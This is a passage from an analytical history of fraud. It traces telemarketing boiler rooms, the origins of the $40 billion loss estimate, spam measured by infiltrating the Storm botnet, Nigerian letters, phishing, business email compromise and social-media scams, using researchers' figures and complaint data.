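Neal Shover and Glenn Coffey, researchers funded by the US Justice Department, interviewed 47 telemarketers convicted in federal court: 22 owners, 8 managers and 17 sales agents. They checked the offenders' accounts against the reports officials had prepared for sentencing. The National Institute of Justice's *Telemarketing Predators* (2005) summarises the results.

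On average, the offenders had spent eight years in telemarketing. Most came from secure families and had found the work through a newspaper advertisement or a friend who boasted about the money. Most had no previous experience in sales. Only 13 had criminal records, seven of them for minor offences. All but one said they had earned at least $1,000 a week, most put their income at $100,000 to $250,000 a year, and five claimed more than $1 million. Few had much of the money left when the police arrested them.

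Most of the offenders interviewed refused to call themselves criminals, and the division of labour made this easier. Agents said the owners had hidden the fraud from them, while owners blamed rogue agents. Several said they could not or would not stop when they learned of an investigation. One said the police raided his phone room and took everything except the database of leads, which he compared to leaving a pile of drugs in front of an addict. The room went back to work.

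The interviews are good evidence on recruitment, pay and excuses, but the sample has 30 owners and managers and only 17 agents. The trade must have had far more agents than bosses, since Gould alone had employed up to 30 people. Someone who answered an advertisement, realised what the job was and left after a week would be very unlikely to appear in the sample. Operators who were clever or lucky enough to avoid conviction are also missing.

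This matters most for the finding that the threat of punishment had not deterred these offenders. Anyone it had deterred would not have been in prison or on probation for telemarketing fraud, so the researchers could hardly have found anything else. Interviews with convicts cannot show whether longer sentences kept other people out of the business.

### Thirty years to a wire fraud law, forty more to a telemarketing law

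The mail fraud statute covered a telephone swindle only if someone used the post to carry it out. Many victims posted a cheque, but a careful swindler could avoid the post. In 1952, about three decades after boiler rooms became common, Congress closed the gap with the wire fraud statute, which made it a federal crime to use interstate wire, radio or television communications for a scheme to defraud. By then prosecutors could also use the securities laws against people who sold worthless stock.

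The wire fraud statute could be used against boiler rooms, since most of their calls crossed state lines. But federal prosecutors had little reason to spend months on a case as small as a customer's $395 loss on vitamins, and local police could not easily pursue a company two thousand miles away.

Congress dealt with this in the *Telemarketing and Consumer Fraud and Abuse Prevention Act* (1994), which became law on 16 August. The act required the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, to write rules against deceptive telemarketing within a year. It also let state attorneys general sue in federal court, where one state could obtain an order stopping a company nationwide. Victims could sue too, but only if each had lost more than $50,000. The resulting Telemarketing Sales Rule took effect on 31 December 1995, five and a half years after the hearing on Orange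 County.

The FBI had meanwhile turned to undercover work, and in 1993 it revealed Operation Disconnect, an investigation of boiler rooms. For Operation Senior Sentinel, retired volunteers answered the telephone while investigators recorded the callers. The recordings solved an old problem of evidence, because a sales call, unlike a letter, normally leaves no record except the memories of the two people on it. In December 1995 the authorities announced more than 400 arrests in 14 states. In Chattanooga, Tennessee, another centre of prize fraud, a task force had won fifty convictions by the end of 1996, with prison sentences averaging almost three years.

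The clearest sign of success is the decline of recovery rooms. The Telemarketing Sales Rule barred them from taking a fee until seven business days after the customer got the money back, which removed any profit from a false promise. According to the Federal Trade Commission's *Fraud Against Seniors* (2000), complaints about recovery scams fell 95 percent from their 1995 peak, and the fraud seemed almost to have vanished. Measuring from the worst year overstates the effect somewhat, and the agency was judging its own work. But a general decline in reporting is unlikely to explain the fall, because the FTC had opened a free complaint line in 1999 and was hearing from more than 10,000 people a week.

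The improvement didn't last everywhere. The FBI's *Dial "F" for Fraud* (2004) described criminals who posed as law enforcement officers and charged victims of telemarketing fraud a fee to recover their losses.

### Where the $40 billion came from

For more than a decade, American officials said that telemarketing fraud cost $40 billion a year. Early estimates were much lower. Around 1989 the FTC estimated that swindlers had taken at least $1 billion by telephone in the previous year, and other experts put the figure as high as $10 billion. In January 1990 the Alliance Against Fraud in Telemarketing, a coalition of consumer groups, forecast losses of more than $10 billion a year for the coming decade.

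The earliest known use of the $40 billion estimate for telemarketing fraud is in *The Scourge of Telemarketing Fraud*, a December 1991 report by the House Committee on Government Operations. The committee wrote that "various estimates" put consumers' losses "at $3 billion to $15 billion to $40 billion" a year. In that passage, which the FTC later quoted, the committee did not say who made the estimates or how. The highest matches the loss from personal fraud of all kinds in a 1991 national survey, which *Fraud Victimization* (1995) put at more than $40 billion. Someone may have confused the two, but there is no direct evidence of that.

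Congress then used a single number, which rose from $10 billion to $40 billion before the bill became law. The lower figure for the loss appeared in the findings of the *Consumer Protection Telemarketing Act* (1993) when the House passed it in March of that year. The House and the Senate both rewrote the bill over the next seventeen months, and the same sentence in the final act gave the higher figure. Around the time of the final vote, the American Banker's *Telemarketing fraud bill seen near passage* reported an estimate of $10 billion to $40 billion from the National Fraud Information Center, a consumer helpline, and warned that no precise statistics existed.

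In November, the Federal Trade Commission (1994) told a county committee in New York that consumers "lose between $3 and $40 billion each year". It took the range from the 1991 report but left out the middle figure and the word "estimates". In 2000 the agency again presented the range as an estimate, still citing the 1991 report. The range had not changed in nine years, although telemarketing had grown enormously.

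Other officials used only the top of the range. At the 1996 Senate hearing, the chairman said $40 billion and two other senators said $60 billion. Gould, the only person in the room who had run such a business, said about $700 million. The Congressional Research Service (2004) attributed the $40 billion to "some estimates", but the FBI gave it as fact the same week and added that only 33 US corporations had taken in more money. In the same article, the FBI reported that a large international crackdown had found losses of just over $1 billion among more than 5 million victims. The National Institute of Justice also gave the $40 billion as fact at the start of its 2005 summary of the offender interviews.

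The $40 billion figure is still in *15 U.S.C. § 6101*, because Congress has never amended its findings. In January 2026, the *Fraud Prevention* page of the City of Santa Fe Springs, California, still gave $40 billion as the yearly loss from fraudulent telemarketing and direct mail.

Gould's accounts allow a rough check. His three companies took about $6 million in eighteen months, or some $4 million a year. At that rate per room, 200 rooms in Orange County would have taken $800 million a year, close to what Overtoom told Congress. For the national total to reach $40 billion, about 10,000 such rooms would have had to stay open all year, and the average American household would have had to lose more than $400 a year. Gould's figure of $700 million looks too low, because it would require only about 175 rooms, fewer than prosecutors counted in Orange County alone. A total of $3 billion would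 require about 750 rooms, which is easier to believe. The $40 billion figure is therefore improbable, but these sums rest on one swindler's memory and one prosecutor's estimate and are too rough to replace it.

### After the big rooms

In October 1999 the North American Securities Administrators Association, which represents state regulators, reported in *Telemarketing fraud still flourishing in the age of the Internet* that small "rip and tear" operations had replaced most of the large boiler rooms. In each, two or three people worked from home or a hotel room with mobile phones and a temporary post office box, and left before anyone could trace them. The regulators attributed the change to repeated crackdowns, new technology and the spread of answering machines.

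If they were right, enforcement had changed how telephone fraudsters organised themselves but possibly little else, because a hundred gangs of three can make as many calls as ten rooms of thirty. Smaller gangs would probably find it harder to run a full system of fronters and reloaders, which might reduce the loss per victim, but nobody measured this.

The regulators were more confident about the change than their evidence justified. That evidence comes mainly from one Californian official, Bill McDonald, and the announcement contains no count of rooms of any size. It also describes a new task force to crack down on large boiler rooms in southern California, so some must have remained. Shover and Coffey's research also found that boiler rooms had become less common because they attracted the police, which supports the general direction of the change. But small gangs are harder to find, so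 anyone who knows the trade through investigations will tend to miscount them.

The regulators also said that swindlers still sold most bogus investments by telephone, despite the growth in internet fraud. That is plausible for 1999, when fewer than half of US households were online, but the claim depends on what counts as telephone fraud. Swindlers were already using websites, direct mail and television advertisements to get people to contact them, then closing the sale by telephone. "The hard sell is hard to do with a computer screen," McDonald said. A survey that asked victims how the offender first reached them would have classed many of these cases as internet, mail or television fraud. The internet had taken over some of the work of finding victims, as the lead broker's postcards had before, but the telephone was still better for winning their trust.

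### When calls became almost free

Gould's telephone bill was between a tenth and a third of his takings. A room with such costs had to choose its targets with some care, so it paid for leads. It also had to give fronters a share of every first sale, and they would stay only if they sold often enough to earn a living.

Internet calling removed most of both costs. It carries speech as data, so a call to another continent costs about as much as one across the street, and during the 2000s it became cheap and reliable enough for any small business. In a robocall, a computer dials thousands of numbers and plays a recorded message to whoever answers. The message asks the listener to press a key or call back, and only those who do reach a salesperson. The recording does the fronter's job of sorting the few likely buyers from everyone else, without wages or commission.

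Suppose a robocall costs one cent and one in 20,000 people called sends $500. A hundred thousand calls then cost $1,000 and bring in $2,500. No fronter on commission would make 20,000 calls for a share of one $500 sale. Robocalls therefore made pitches profitable even when nearly everyone ignored them, and made lists of likely victims less necessary.

Internet calling also made it easy to lie about where a call came from. The caller's equipment supplies the number that appears on the recipient's screen, and for years telephone companies passed it on without checking. A caller abroad could display a local number or that of a government office, which is called spoofing. This improved on a trick the FTC had noticed in 1994, when boiler rooms in Canada gave out American-style 800 numbers so that customers did not realise they were calling another country.

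The rooms had started moving abroad before internet calling existed. In 1990 the Alliance Against Fraud in Telemarketing forecast that falling international call rates would let them operate from places such as Costa Rica, the Bahamas and Liberia. In 1994 the FTC reported that gemstone sellers in Canada had taken tens of millions of dollars from Americans. It said that it had little power to compel evidence from people outside the United States, and that its usual informants, such as former employees and local police, were harder to reach. Internet calling helped rooms operate beyond easy reach of American investigators in countries with much lower wages and many English-speaking call-centre workers, above all India, where police raided several such centres in 2016.

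The pitch changed as well. A government impostor claims to be from the tax authority or the police and says the victim will be arrested unless they pay a debt at once. In a technical-support scam, the caller claims to work for a well-known software company and to have detected a virus on the victim's computer. He persuades the victim to let him control the machine remotely, points to harmless error messages, and charges for a repair or gets into the victim's bank account. Spoofing makes the government impostor more credible, and widespread home computers made the technical-support scam possible. Both work faster than Gould's reloaders, who spent months befriending a victim. The impostor tries to frighten the victim into paying before the call ends. Cloned voices are a later addition to this kind of call.

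Since 2003 American authorities have responded with a Do Not Call list and, more recently, with technology to authenticate callers' numbers. Neither has ended robocalls, but counts of calls are a poor measure of the fraud they cause. *Do Americans Receive More Than 33 Million Scam Robocalls a Day*, on the telecoms trade website Commsrisk, traces the figure in its title to estimates by YouMail, which makes call-blocking software. The footnote to the claim took at least 45.87 billion robocalls a year and assumed that 37 percent were scams. That gives 1.4 billion a month, or about 46 million a day, not 33 million. More importantly, nobody knows how many recipients answered or paid.

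Complaints to the FTC are more recent, but they share this weakness, since people can complain about a robocall that cost them nothing. According to Commsrisk, complaints about robocalls doubled between December 2024 and September 2025. December may be an unusually quiet month, so comparing one September with the next would better show whether calls are increasing. In October 2025 the count fell to zero because a government shutdown stopped the agency from recording complaints.

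## Email, from measurements inside spam and phishing operations

Internet calling made telephone fraud cheap in the 2000s, but contacting people by email was already cheaper. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) put the cost of producing and posting a thousand advertising letters at $250 to $1,000. A spammer could hire someone to send a million emails for just under $80. Each email therefore cost at most one three-thousandth as much as a letter.

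Much spam, or unsolicited bulk email, advertises goods that really are for sale. But fraudsters also use it to reach people, and researchers have measured spam more closely than contact through any earlier technology.

### From airmail to email

In the 1980s a version of the Spanish Prisoner began arriving in letters from Nigeria. The writer usually claimed to be an official or banker with millions of dollars to move abroad, and offered a share to anyone who would lend a bank account. Those who agreed were then asked to pay fees and bribes. The nickname "419" comes from the Nigerian Criminal Code's article on fraud, according to *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, a blog post by the security consultancy flyingpenguin.

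Postage was expensive enough that many senders used counterfeit stamps, and in the late 1990s American postal inspectors were destroying their letters in bulk. Sending a fax meant paying for an international call. Email removed both costs, and by about 2000 the same stories were reaching ordinary households as well as businesses. But only contact had become cheaper, and someone still had to answer each reply, forge the documents and keep the victim hopeful for weeks.

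Complaints rose much faster than known losses. For 2001, the FBI's complaint centre counted roughly 2,600 complaints about Nigerian letters, but only 16 came from people who said they had lost money, and their losses totalled $345,000. The number of complaints mostly reflected how many people had received a letter.

### Twenty-eight sales

Kanich and colleagues infiltrated the Storm botnet to find out how often spam works. A botnet is a network of computers that criminals control through malicious software, usually without the owners' knowledge. Storm's operators ran a few master servers, which sent orders to infected machines called proxies. The proxies passed the orders to other infected machines, called workers, which sent the spam.

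The researchers infected eight of their own machines, which Storm then used as proxies. This let the researchers alter the instructions passing through those machines to the workers. In spam for an online pharmacy, they replaced the link with one to their own copy of the site. Storm would have sent the messages anyway, and the copy collected no payment or personal details. When a visitor clicked "Checkout", the copy recorded what was in the basket and showed an error message.

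The pharmacy campaign ran from 21 March to 15 April 2008:

| Stage | Number | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Messages the workers had orders to send | 347,590,389 | |
| Messages that mail servers accepted (estimate) | 82,700,000 | About 1 in 4 |
| Visits to the site by people | 10,522 | About 1 in 7,900 |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | About 1 in 376 |

The visit count excludes visits by security companies' software, which made most of the requests to the site. The 28 "sales" are attempted purchases, since nobody knows whether the customers would have entered a valid card number. All but one were for a male-enhancement product. They totaled $2,731.88, and there was one attempt per 12.4 million messages.

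Kanich and colleagues estimated that their proxies handled about 1.5 percent of Storm's network, so the whole pharmacy campaign would have brought in some $7,000 a day. Their yearly figure of $3.5 million assumes the campaign never paused. With pauses like those they observed, it would be about $2.6 million. Both figures are far below the estimate of an IBM researcher, who had said Storm's spam was making "millions and millions of dollars every day". The paper's estimate is still rough because it rests on only 28 purchases, and luck alone could have produced anything from about 19 to 40.

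The campaign would have lost money for anyone who paid to have the spam sent. At $80 per million, 350 million messages would have cost more than $25,000, about ten times the sales revenue, and the online pharmacy would probably have kept half of that revenue. The researchers concluded that Storm's operators were probably running the pharmacy campaign themselves. As further evidence, the campaign's target addresses had almost exactly the same distribution as those Storm targeted to infect new machines.

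One of those infection campaigns invited people to download software for viewing an electronic postcard. After some 84 million messages, 316 people ran the researchers' harmless substitute, or about one per 265,000 messages. That is nearly fifty times the pharmacy's rate. The two offers differed in too many ways to isolate the reason, but the pharmacy's request for money probably put many people off.

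Researchers could not have calculated any of these rates from complaint records, because the millions of people who ignored the message had no loss to report and satisfied customers had no reason to complain. Infiltration shows how many attempts failed, which is needed to judge whether cheaper contact is profitable.

Each measurement from inside a spam operation covers only that operation. Kanich and colleagues warned against applying their rates to other campaigns, and they mention Howard Carmack, the "Buffalo Spammer", who according to a 2003 newspaper investigation made a sale for about every 2,800 of the ten million messages he sent to advertise a herbal stimulant. If both figures are right, his messages produced sales more than 4,000 times as often as Storm's. Better filters and warier readers may explain part of the gap. So may differences in the product or address list, or exaggeration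 by Carmack.

### Three banks

*Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011), which shared several researchers with the Storm study, followed spam from the message to the payment. The researchers collected nearly a billion links from spam sent between August and October 2010, visited the sites, and identified 45 sales organisations behind the sites that sold medicines, replica luxury goods and software. Most spammers worked for these organisations on commission, typically keeping 30 to 50 percent of each sale.

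The researchers then attempted 120 purchases with prepaid Visa cards. Of these, 56 went through, and 49 of those orders arrived. The pills came mostly from India and the watches from China. The sellers broke other laws, such as those on medicines and trademarks, but most did not take the money without sending the goods. Measurements of this trade are therefore better evidence about the cost of contacting people than about how much people lose to fraud.

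To accept cards, a seller needs an account at a bank that will process the payments. The purchases went through only 13 such banks. Three of them, in Azerbaijan, Latvia and St. Kitts and Nevis, handled payments for the organisations behind more than 95 percent of the spam. The Azerbaijani bank alone accounted for over 60 percent.

Other parts of the business also looked concentrated. One Russian company had registered almost 40 percent of the advertised domains. But a spammer could buy a new domain for under a dollar and rent another server almost immediately, whereas a new bank account took days or weeks to arrange, and few banks wanted such customers. The researchers kept buying for four more months, during which many sellers changed banks but only one new bank appeared.

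Levchenko and colleagues suggested that American card-issuing banks refuse to pay the banks on that list, and later efforts to cut spammers off from their banks built on the finding. The 95 percent is a share of spam, not of sales, and depends on the assumption that each organisation used the same bank for all its sites. More importantly, the finding applies only to shops that take cards. A writer of 419 letters can ask for a cash transfer, and a phisher can move stolen money through the accounts of people recruited for the purpose.

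### A $20 billion nuisance

*The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimates that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year and brought spammers and the merchants they advertised about $200 million a year worldwide. That is about $100 in costs to other people for every dollar of revenue. The ratio would be higher if both figures covered the same countries, because the costs are only American and the revenue is global.

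The revenue figure draws on infiltration studies, while the cost figure depends heavily on the value assigned to people's time. If recognising and deleting a message takes five seconds and an hour is worth $25, each message costs about 3.5 cents, and 800 million a day would cost $10 billion a year. Halving either the seconds or the hourly value would cut the total by $5 billion. The number of messages that get past filters matters just as much. Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012), by an economist who had discussed the paper at a conference, puts the number at 900,000 a day. That is probably a slip for 900 million, because 900,000 messages a day at 3.5 cents each would cost only about $11 million a year.

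Chiao and MacKie-Mason (2012) argue that spam which neither deceives nor harms is advertising, and that some recipients want it. The people who tried to buy from Storm's spam were among them, but they were so few that their benefit could hardly offset the time everyone else lost.

The $20 billion includes the cost of filters and servers and the time people spend deleting messages, none of which goes to an offender, so it is not a measure of fraud losses. Rao and Reiley considered their total cautious, noting that others often cited $50 billion.

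### Why say Nigeria?

People who send 419 emails lie about almost everything, so they could easily claim to be writing from a country that readers don't associate with fraud. In *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* (2012), Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, proposed that naming Nigeria helps them. He reasoned that sending the first email costs almost nothing, but the fraudster must then spend time on everyone who answers. Some of these people realise what is going on and drop out without paying, as StatsChat's *Why Nigeria?* (2012) explains. An absurd first message discourages them from replying.

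A simple version of the argument gives the profit per person contacted:

profit = d·t·G − (1 − d)·f·C

Here d is the share of people who are viable victims, meaning they would eventually pay, and t is the share of viable victims who reply. G is the gain from each viable victim who replies, f is the reply rate among everyone else, and C is the cost of pursuing a reply from someone who would never pay.

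Suppose one person in a thousand would pay a fraudster $2,000, 90 percent of those people reply, and corresponding with someone who never pays costs the fraudster $20. The expected gain is 0.001 × 0.9 × $2,000, or $1.80 per person contacted. If a fraction f of the people who would never pay also reply, the expected waste is 0.999 × f × $20 per person contacted. The fraudster loses money when f exceeds about 9 percent.

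Suppose he sends a believable letter to 100,000 people, of whom 100 are viable. Ninety of those reply and pay $180,000, but 12 percent of the others also reply, and corresponding with them costs about $240,000, so he loses about $60,000. A cruder letter mentioning Nigeria attracts only 60 of the viable people, who pay $120,000. If it also cuts replies from the rest to 1 percent, the wasted correspondence costs about $20,000 and he makes about $100,000.

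The rarer viable victims are, the more selective the scammer must be. If only one person in a million is viable, the share of people who won't pay but still reply must fall from 9 percent to about 0.009 percent, or one in 11,000, for him to break even. In one of Herley's examples, a tenfold fall in the density of viable victims cuts the number he can profitably find by a factor of a thousand.

Herley's argument is a model, which he did not test by comparing replies to different letters. Senders had simpler reasons to mention Nigeria. Many lived there, so their story had to explain their telephone numbers and where the money was going, and many copied old scripts. flyingpenguin objects, citing a linguist's research, that the victims were mainly well-educated people such as professors, doctors, lawyers and bankers. That would count against the idea that the letters select for ignorance, but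 it fits the model well enough, because a viable victim is just someone who will pay, and professionals have more money to send.

In this model, if AI took over most of the correspondence and cut C from $20 to $2, the break-even value of f would rise from 9 percent to 90 percent. Fraudsters could then profitably use more believable stories to reach viable victims who currently delete anything that mentions Nigeria, though they would still have to collect the money.

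### Phishing

Phishers obtain passwords and other account details by posing as an organisation the victim already deals with. In the mid-1990s they pretended to be staff of the internet provider America Online, and from about 2003 they increasingly imitated banks and payment services. A typical email warns of a problem with the victim's account and links to a copy of the real login page. Because the victim already trusts the bank, the phisher does not need to build trust through weeks of letters.

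The best inside data on phishing come from companies whose services phishers use. In *Handcrafted Fraud and Extortion* (2014), Elie Bursztein and colleagues at Google examined phishing pages built with Google's own online forms. On average, about 14 percent of visitors filled in a page, with a range from 3 percent for the least successful page to 45 percent for the most successful. By comparison, only about 0.3 percent of Storm's visitors tried to buy anything. People probably give up a password more readily than they make a purchase because it feels free.

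The Google researchers also gave phishers the passwords to decoy accounts. The phishers logged in to a fifth of these within half an hour. They searched each mailbox for anything valuable, and often wrote to the owner's contacts with a story about being robbed abroad and needing money. A hijacked account let them email many people who trusted its owner.

A stolen password is worth only what someone can take from the account before the owner or the bank intervenes. Early estimates of the trade in stolen credentials often added up the value of the card numbers and passwords offered in criminal chatrooms. Herley and Dinei Florêncio, whose work Levchenko and colleagues discuss, objected that these estimates confused claimed losses with actual ones. They argued that sellers cheated buyers so often that few participants could be earning much.

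Phishing produces many complaints but small reported losses. In 2024 IC3 received about 193,000 complaints of phishing and spoofing, with reported losses of $70 million, or roughly $360 per complaint. These figures understate the harm, because phishing is often the first step in another fraud, and IC3 may record the loss under that fraud instead.

### Business email compromise

In business email compromise, the offender forges or hijacks a business email account to redirect a payment. He may pose as the chief executive and ask for an urgent transfer, or as a supplier with new bank details. Glasgow stockbrokers made the same mistake of trusting a forged message in 1900, with the "Merton" telegram.

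Evaldas Rimasauskas, a Lithuanian, used fraudulent emails to take more than $120 million from Google and Facebook between 2013 and 2015. Both companies bought equipment from Quanta Computer, a Taiwanese manufacturer. Rimasauskas registered a company with the same name in Latvia and opened bank accounts for it in Latvia and Cyprus. Staff at Google and Facebook then received emails that seemed to come from Quanta, with instructions to send payments to those accounts. Forged invoices and contracts helped convince the banks that such large transfers were genuine. He pleaded guilty in 2019 and was sentenced to five years in prison.

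IC3 began tracking this fraud in 2013, and its first figures for a full year are for 2014:

| Year | Complaints | Reported loss | Loss per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 2,417 | $226 million | $94,000 |
| 2015 | 7,838 | $246 million | $31,000 |
| 2016 | 12,005 | $361 million | $30,000 |
| 2017 | 15,690 | $676 million | $43,000 |
| 2018 | 20,373 | $1.30 billion | $64,000 |
| 2019 | 23,775 | $1.78 billion | $75,000 |
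| 2020 | 19,369 | $1.87 billion | $96,000 |
| 2021 | 19,954 | $2.40 billion | $120,000 |
| 2022 | 21,832 | $2.74 billion | $126,000 |
| 2023 | 21,489 | $2.95 billion | $137,000 |
| 2024 | 21,442 | $2.77 billion | $129,000 |

In 2025 the reported loss was about $3 billion.

Complaints of business email compromise to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center rose almost tenfold from 2014 to 2019. Some of the increase must reflect better reporting, since few finance departments had heard of the fraud in 2014 and the FBI was publicising it. By 2017 the center was also including hijacked personal accounts in the count. From 2019 to 2024, complaints fell by a tenth while losses rose by 56 percent, or about 27 percent after inflation. At least among the firms that reported, losses grew because payments were larger, not because there were more victims.

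Reported losses rose by about a tenth between 2022 and 2025, roughly in line with prices, so they show no jump after the release of ChatGPT. Generative AI may still have helped some offenders, and losses might have fallen without it.

The FBI has also published a much larger number, $55 billion for October 2013 to December 2023. It covers victims around the world and includes money offenders tried but failed to take. The centre's yearly loss figures for 2014 to 2023 add up to about $14.5 billion.

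The growth of this fraud shows why targeting paid better than volume. The average complaint in 2024 involved as much money as about 1,300 attempted orders at Storm's pharmacy. At Storm's success rate, getting that many orders would have taken about 16 billion emails. In Herley's terms, a clerk who pays invoices is far more likely to be viable than a random recipient, and G, the gain per victim, is tens of thousands of dollars instead of $100. The offender can therefore still profit after spending days studying a company before writing to it.

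Bulk spammers faced more obstacles than invoice fraudsters. Anyone with a botnet could send the same advertisement, customers expected low prices, and card companies could reverse a payment or close the seller's account. A company that pays a false invoice sends the money by bank transfer and may not notice for weeks, until the real supplier asks why it hasn't been paid.

No study has counted business email compromise attempts stage by stage, as was done for Storm, so the share that succeed is much less certain. Complaints come only from companies that discovered the fraud and chose to report it, and a few very large cases can change a year's total.

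### Filters, authentication and the CAN-SPAM Act

The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 took effect in January 2004, the same month Bill Gates predicted that spam would be solved within two years. It allowed unsolicited commercial email as long as senders used honest subject lines and return addresses, gave a postal address, and stopped writing to anyone who opted out. The act overrode stricter state laws, including a California law that would have required the recipient's consent in advance. Internet providers, state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission could sue under it, but recipients could not.

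The law changed little for fraudsters. Email fraud was already a crime under the wire fraud statute, and someone willing to commit it was unlikely to worry about omitting a postal address. Congress had also asked the Federal Trade Commission to consider a Do Not Email list. The agency advised against it in 2004, partly because spammers could use the list to find working addresses.

Prosecutors used the act to send some large American spammers to prison, but others kept sending. Spam made up roughly half of all email in 2003 and, according to Conversable Economist's *Email Spam Declines?* (2013), 80 to 90 percent in the years before 2012. It fell temporarily at times, such as after the McColo shutdown in 2008, but there was little sign of lasting improvement until 2012, and even then spammers may have been moving to other channels.

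Filters had a clearer effect on spammers' income. Kanich and colleagues had Storm send its pharmacy spam to test accounts as well. Fewer than 7 in 100,000 messages reached the inbox at Gmail, fewer than 2 at Yahoo and none at Hotmail. A filter at the researchers' department let through about 130. If filters had let everything through, the same campaign would almost certainly have sold far more. It could also have used a simpler system, because blacklists of known spam senders had driven spammers to use botnets.

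Filters did not reduce the amount of spam sent, and probably increased it. When each message costs almost nothing, the obvious response to losing most of them is to send more. The effect of filters on spammers' total income is harder to judge than the effect on income per message, because nobody measured revenue the same way before and after filters improved.

A filter works best when thousands of people receive nearly the same message. An email asking one clerk to update a supplier's bank details may contain no link, no attachment and nothing that matches earlier messages.

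Sender authentication was added because email, like the telephone network, originally let senders claim any address they liked. Under the Sender Policy Framework (SPF), the owner of a domain publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) adds a digital signature that the receiving server can check. A third standard, DMARC, published in 2012, ties these checks to the address the reader sees and lets the domain's owner ask other servers to reject messages that fail.

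Together they make it much harder to forge a company's exact address. An offender can still register a domain that differs by one letter and authenticate it properly, or use a real account whose password he has stolen. Losses from business email compromise rose more than tenfold in the decade after DMARC appeared. Authentication may have prevented even larger losses, but the figures provide no evidence that it reduced what these offenders earned.

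## Social media, from complaints, company documents and payment records

An offender who breaks into someone's email account can write to that person's contacts. A hijacked Facebook account also gives him the owner's photographs, family news and job history, and lets him post to hundreds of friends. An article collected in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* describes a recruiter for the Royal Canadian Air Force who lost control of her account in October 2024. The hacker posted a fake employment badge with her face on it and claimed that she was now certified in cryptocurrency. Later posts said that she was rich and had bought land for a dream home. Mike Lavery, a former army officer who had worked with her, invested C$40,000 and lost it. "I thought I was talking to a trusted friend," he told Reuters.

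At least four of her other military colleagues lost money. She estimated that Facebook's owner, Meta, received more than 100 reports about the account before taking it offline. Police traced C$65,000 to Nigeria but had little hope of recovering it.

### Profiles, advertisements and private chats

Swindlers who used *Who's Who* could look up only prominent people. On social media, a stranger may learn from an ordinary person's profile that they have just divorced, fallen ill or started looking for work, and can then invent a profile to suit that person. In 2022 Meta found a network of more than 100,000 accounts whose operators posed as American soldiers in war zones and were sending millions of messages a week to charm Facebook users out of their money.

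Fraudsters can also buy advertisements. The FTC's *Social media* (2023) points out that they get the same tools as honest businesses, so they can choose an audience by age, interests or past purchases. They can delete critical comments under an advertisement, so later viewers see no warning. Meta's software shows people more of whatever they click on, so someone who clicks on one scam advertisement will probably see others. This helps fraudsters reach people who have already shown interest, without buying lists of them as boiler rooms had to.

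Once a victim responds, the offender often moves the conversation to a private chat on an app such as WhatsApp. A telephone salesman can talk to only one person at a time, but someone typing messages can keep several conversations going and take a few minutes to think of a reply. Messages to another continent cost almost nothing, whereas months of daily calls to each victim would have been very expensive at the prices Gould's phone rooms paid.

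### Reported losses since 2020

The FTC asks people who report a fraud how the offender first reached them. In April 2026 the FTC published these totals for frauds that began on social media:

| Year | Reported loss | Increase on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $261 million | |
| 2021 | $789 million | 202% |
| 2022 | $1.2 billion | 52% |
| 2023 | $1.5 billion | 25% |
| 2024 | $1.9 billion | 27% |
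| 2025 | $2.1 billion | 11% |

Growth in reported losses fell from about 200 percent in 2021 to about 11 percent in 2025, possibly because fraudsters were running out of new people to reach, but those are the two least reliable rates. The FTC improved its questions about contact method in October 2020, which may have added to the 2021 jump. In 2025 a government shutdown stopped the FTC from collecting reports for 43 days, about 12 percent of the year. If people had reported losses at the same rate during the shutdown, the total would have been about $2.4 billion, 25 percent more than in 2024. Some victims probably waited and reported later, so the true growth rate was most likely between 11 and 25 percent. That range is too wide to show whether growth slowed after 2024.

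The growth in losses had slowed since 2021, as growth from a small base usually does. Growth in the number of users does not explain the rise in losses, because about seven in ten American adults already used social media before the pandemic.

Larger losses per victim explain more of the increase. In 2021 about 95,000 people reported losing money to frauds that began on social media, according to the FTC. The average loss was about $8,100, although half of the victims lost less than $468. From January 2021 to June 2023 the agency counted about 258,000 such reports, or 103,000 a year, with an average loss of about $10,500. The second count includes reports passed on by other organisations, so the number of people reporting losses may hardly have grown. Business email compromise followed the same pattern after 2019.

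The victims also became older. In the first half of 2023, 21 percent of people in their sixties who reported a loss said the fraud began on social media, as did 15 percent of those in their seventies. By 2025 the shares had risen to 29 and 23 percent. The share among people in their twenties was already 38 percent in 2023, and among those aged 18 to 29 it was 40 percent in 2025, so any saturation was mainly among the young.

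### A larger share does not always mean more fraud

Among people who reported losing money in 2025 and said how the fraud began, 31 percent named a website or app, 28 percent social media, 11 percent a phone call, 10 percent email and 7 percent a text message. The first two categories are hard to separate, because an advertisement on Facebook often leads to a fake shop on another website.

Social media came first by money lost, but according to PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says*, text messages came first when the FTC also counted reports from people who had lost nothing. The FTC noted that in 2024, 70 percent of people who reported a contact on social media had lost money. This does not mean that 70 percent of attempts succeed, because someone who scrolls past a fake advertisement may not recognise it as a fraud and has little reason to report it.

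A channel's share of fraud can rise just because fraudsters move to it from another channel. Suppose 1,000 people lose money each year, 300 of them through phone calls and 200 through social media. If some gangs stop calling and start buying advertisements, the next year might bring 200 victims by phone and 300 through social media. Social media's share would rise from 20 to 30 percent, although the total number of victims had not changed. In the National Consumers League's *Top Scams of 2025* (2026), contact through the web rose 36 percent from the year before and contact by phone fell 42 percent, which is consistent with such displacement. But the league had only 1,376 complaints, all from people who chose to write to it.

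The FTC's much larger series shows little sign of such a switch. Social media accounted for 27 percent of loss reports in 2021 and 28 percent in 2025, while the money reported lost through it rose by a factor of 2.7. Losses through other channels must also have grown a good deal, since reported losses across all channels rose by nearly 430 percent from 2020 to 2025, according to the FTC. So after 2021, fraud on social media probably grew along with other fraud, for reasons that were at least partly shared, and did not simply take victims from the telephone and email.

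### What Meta earned from scam advertising

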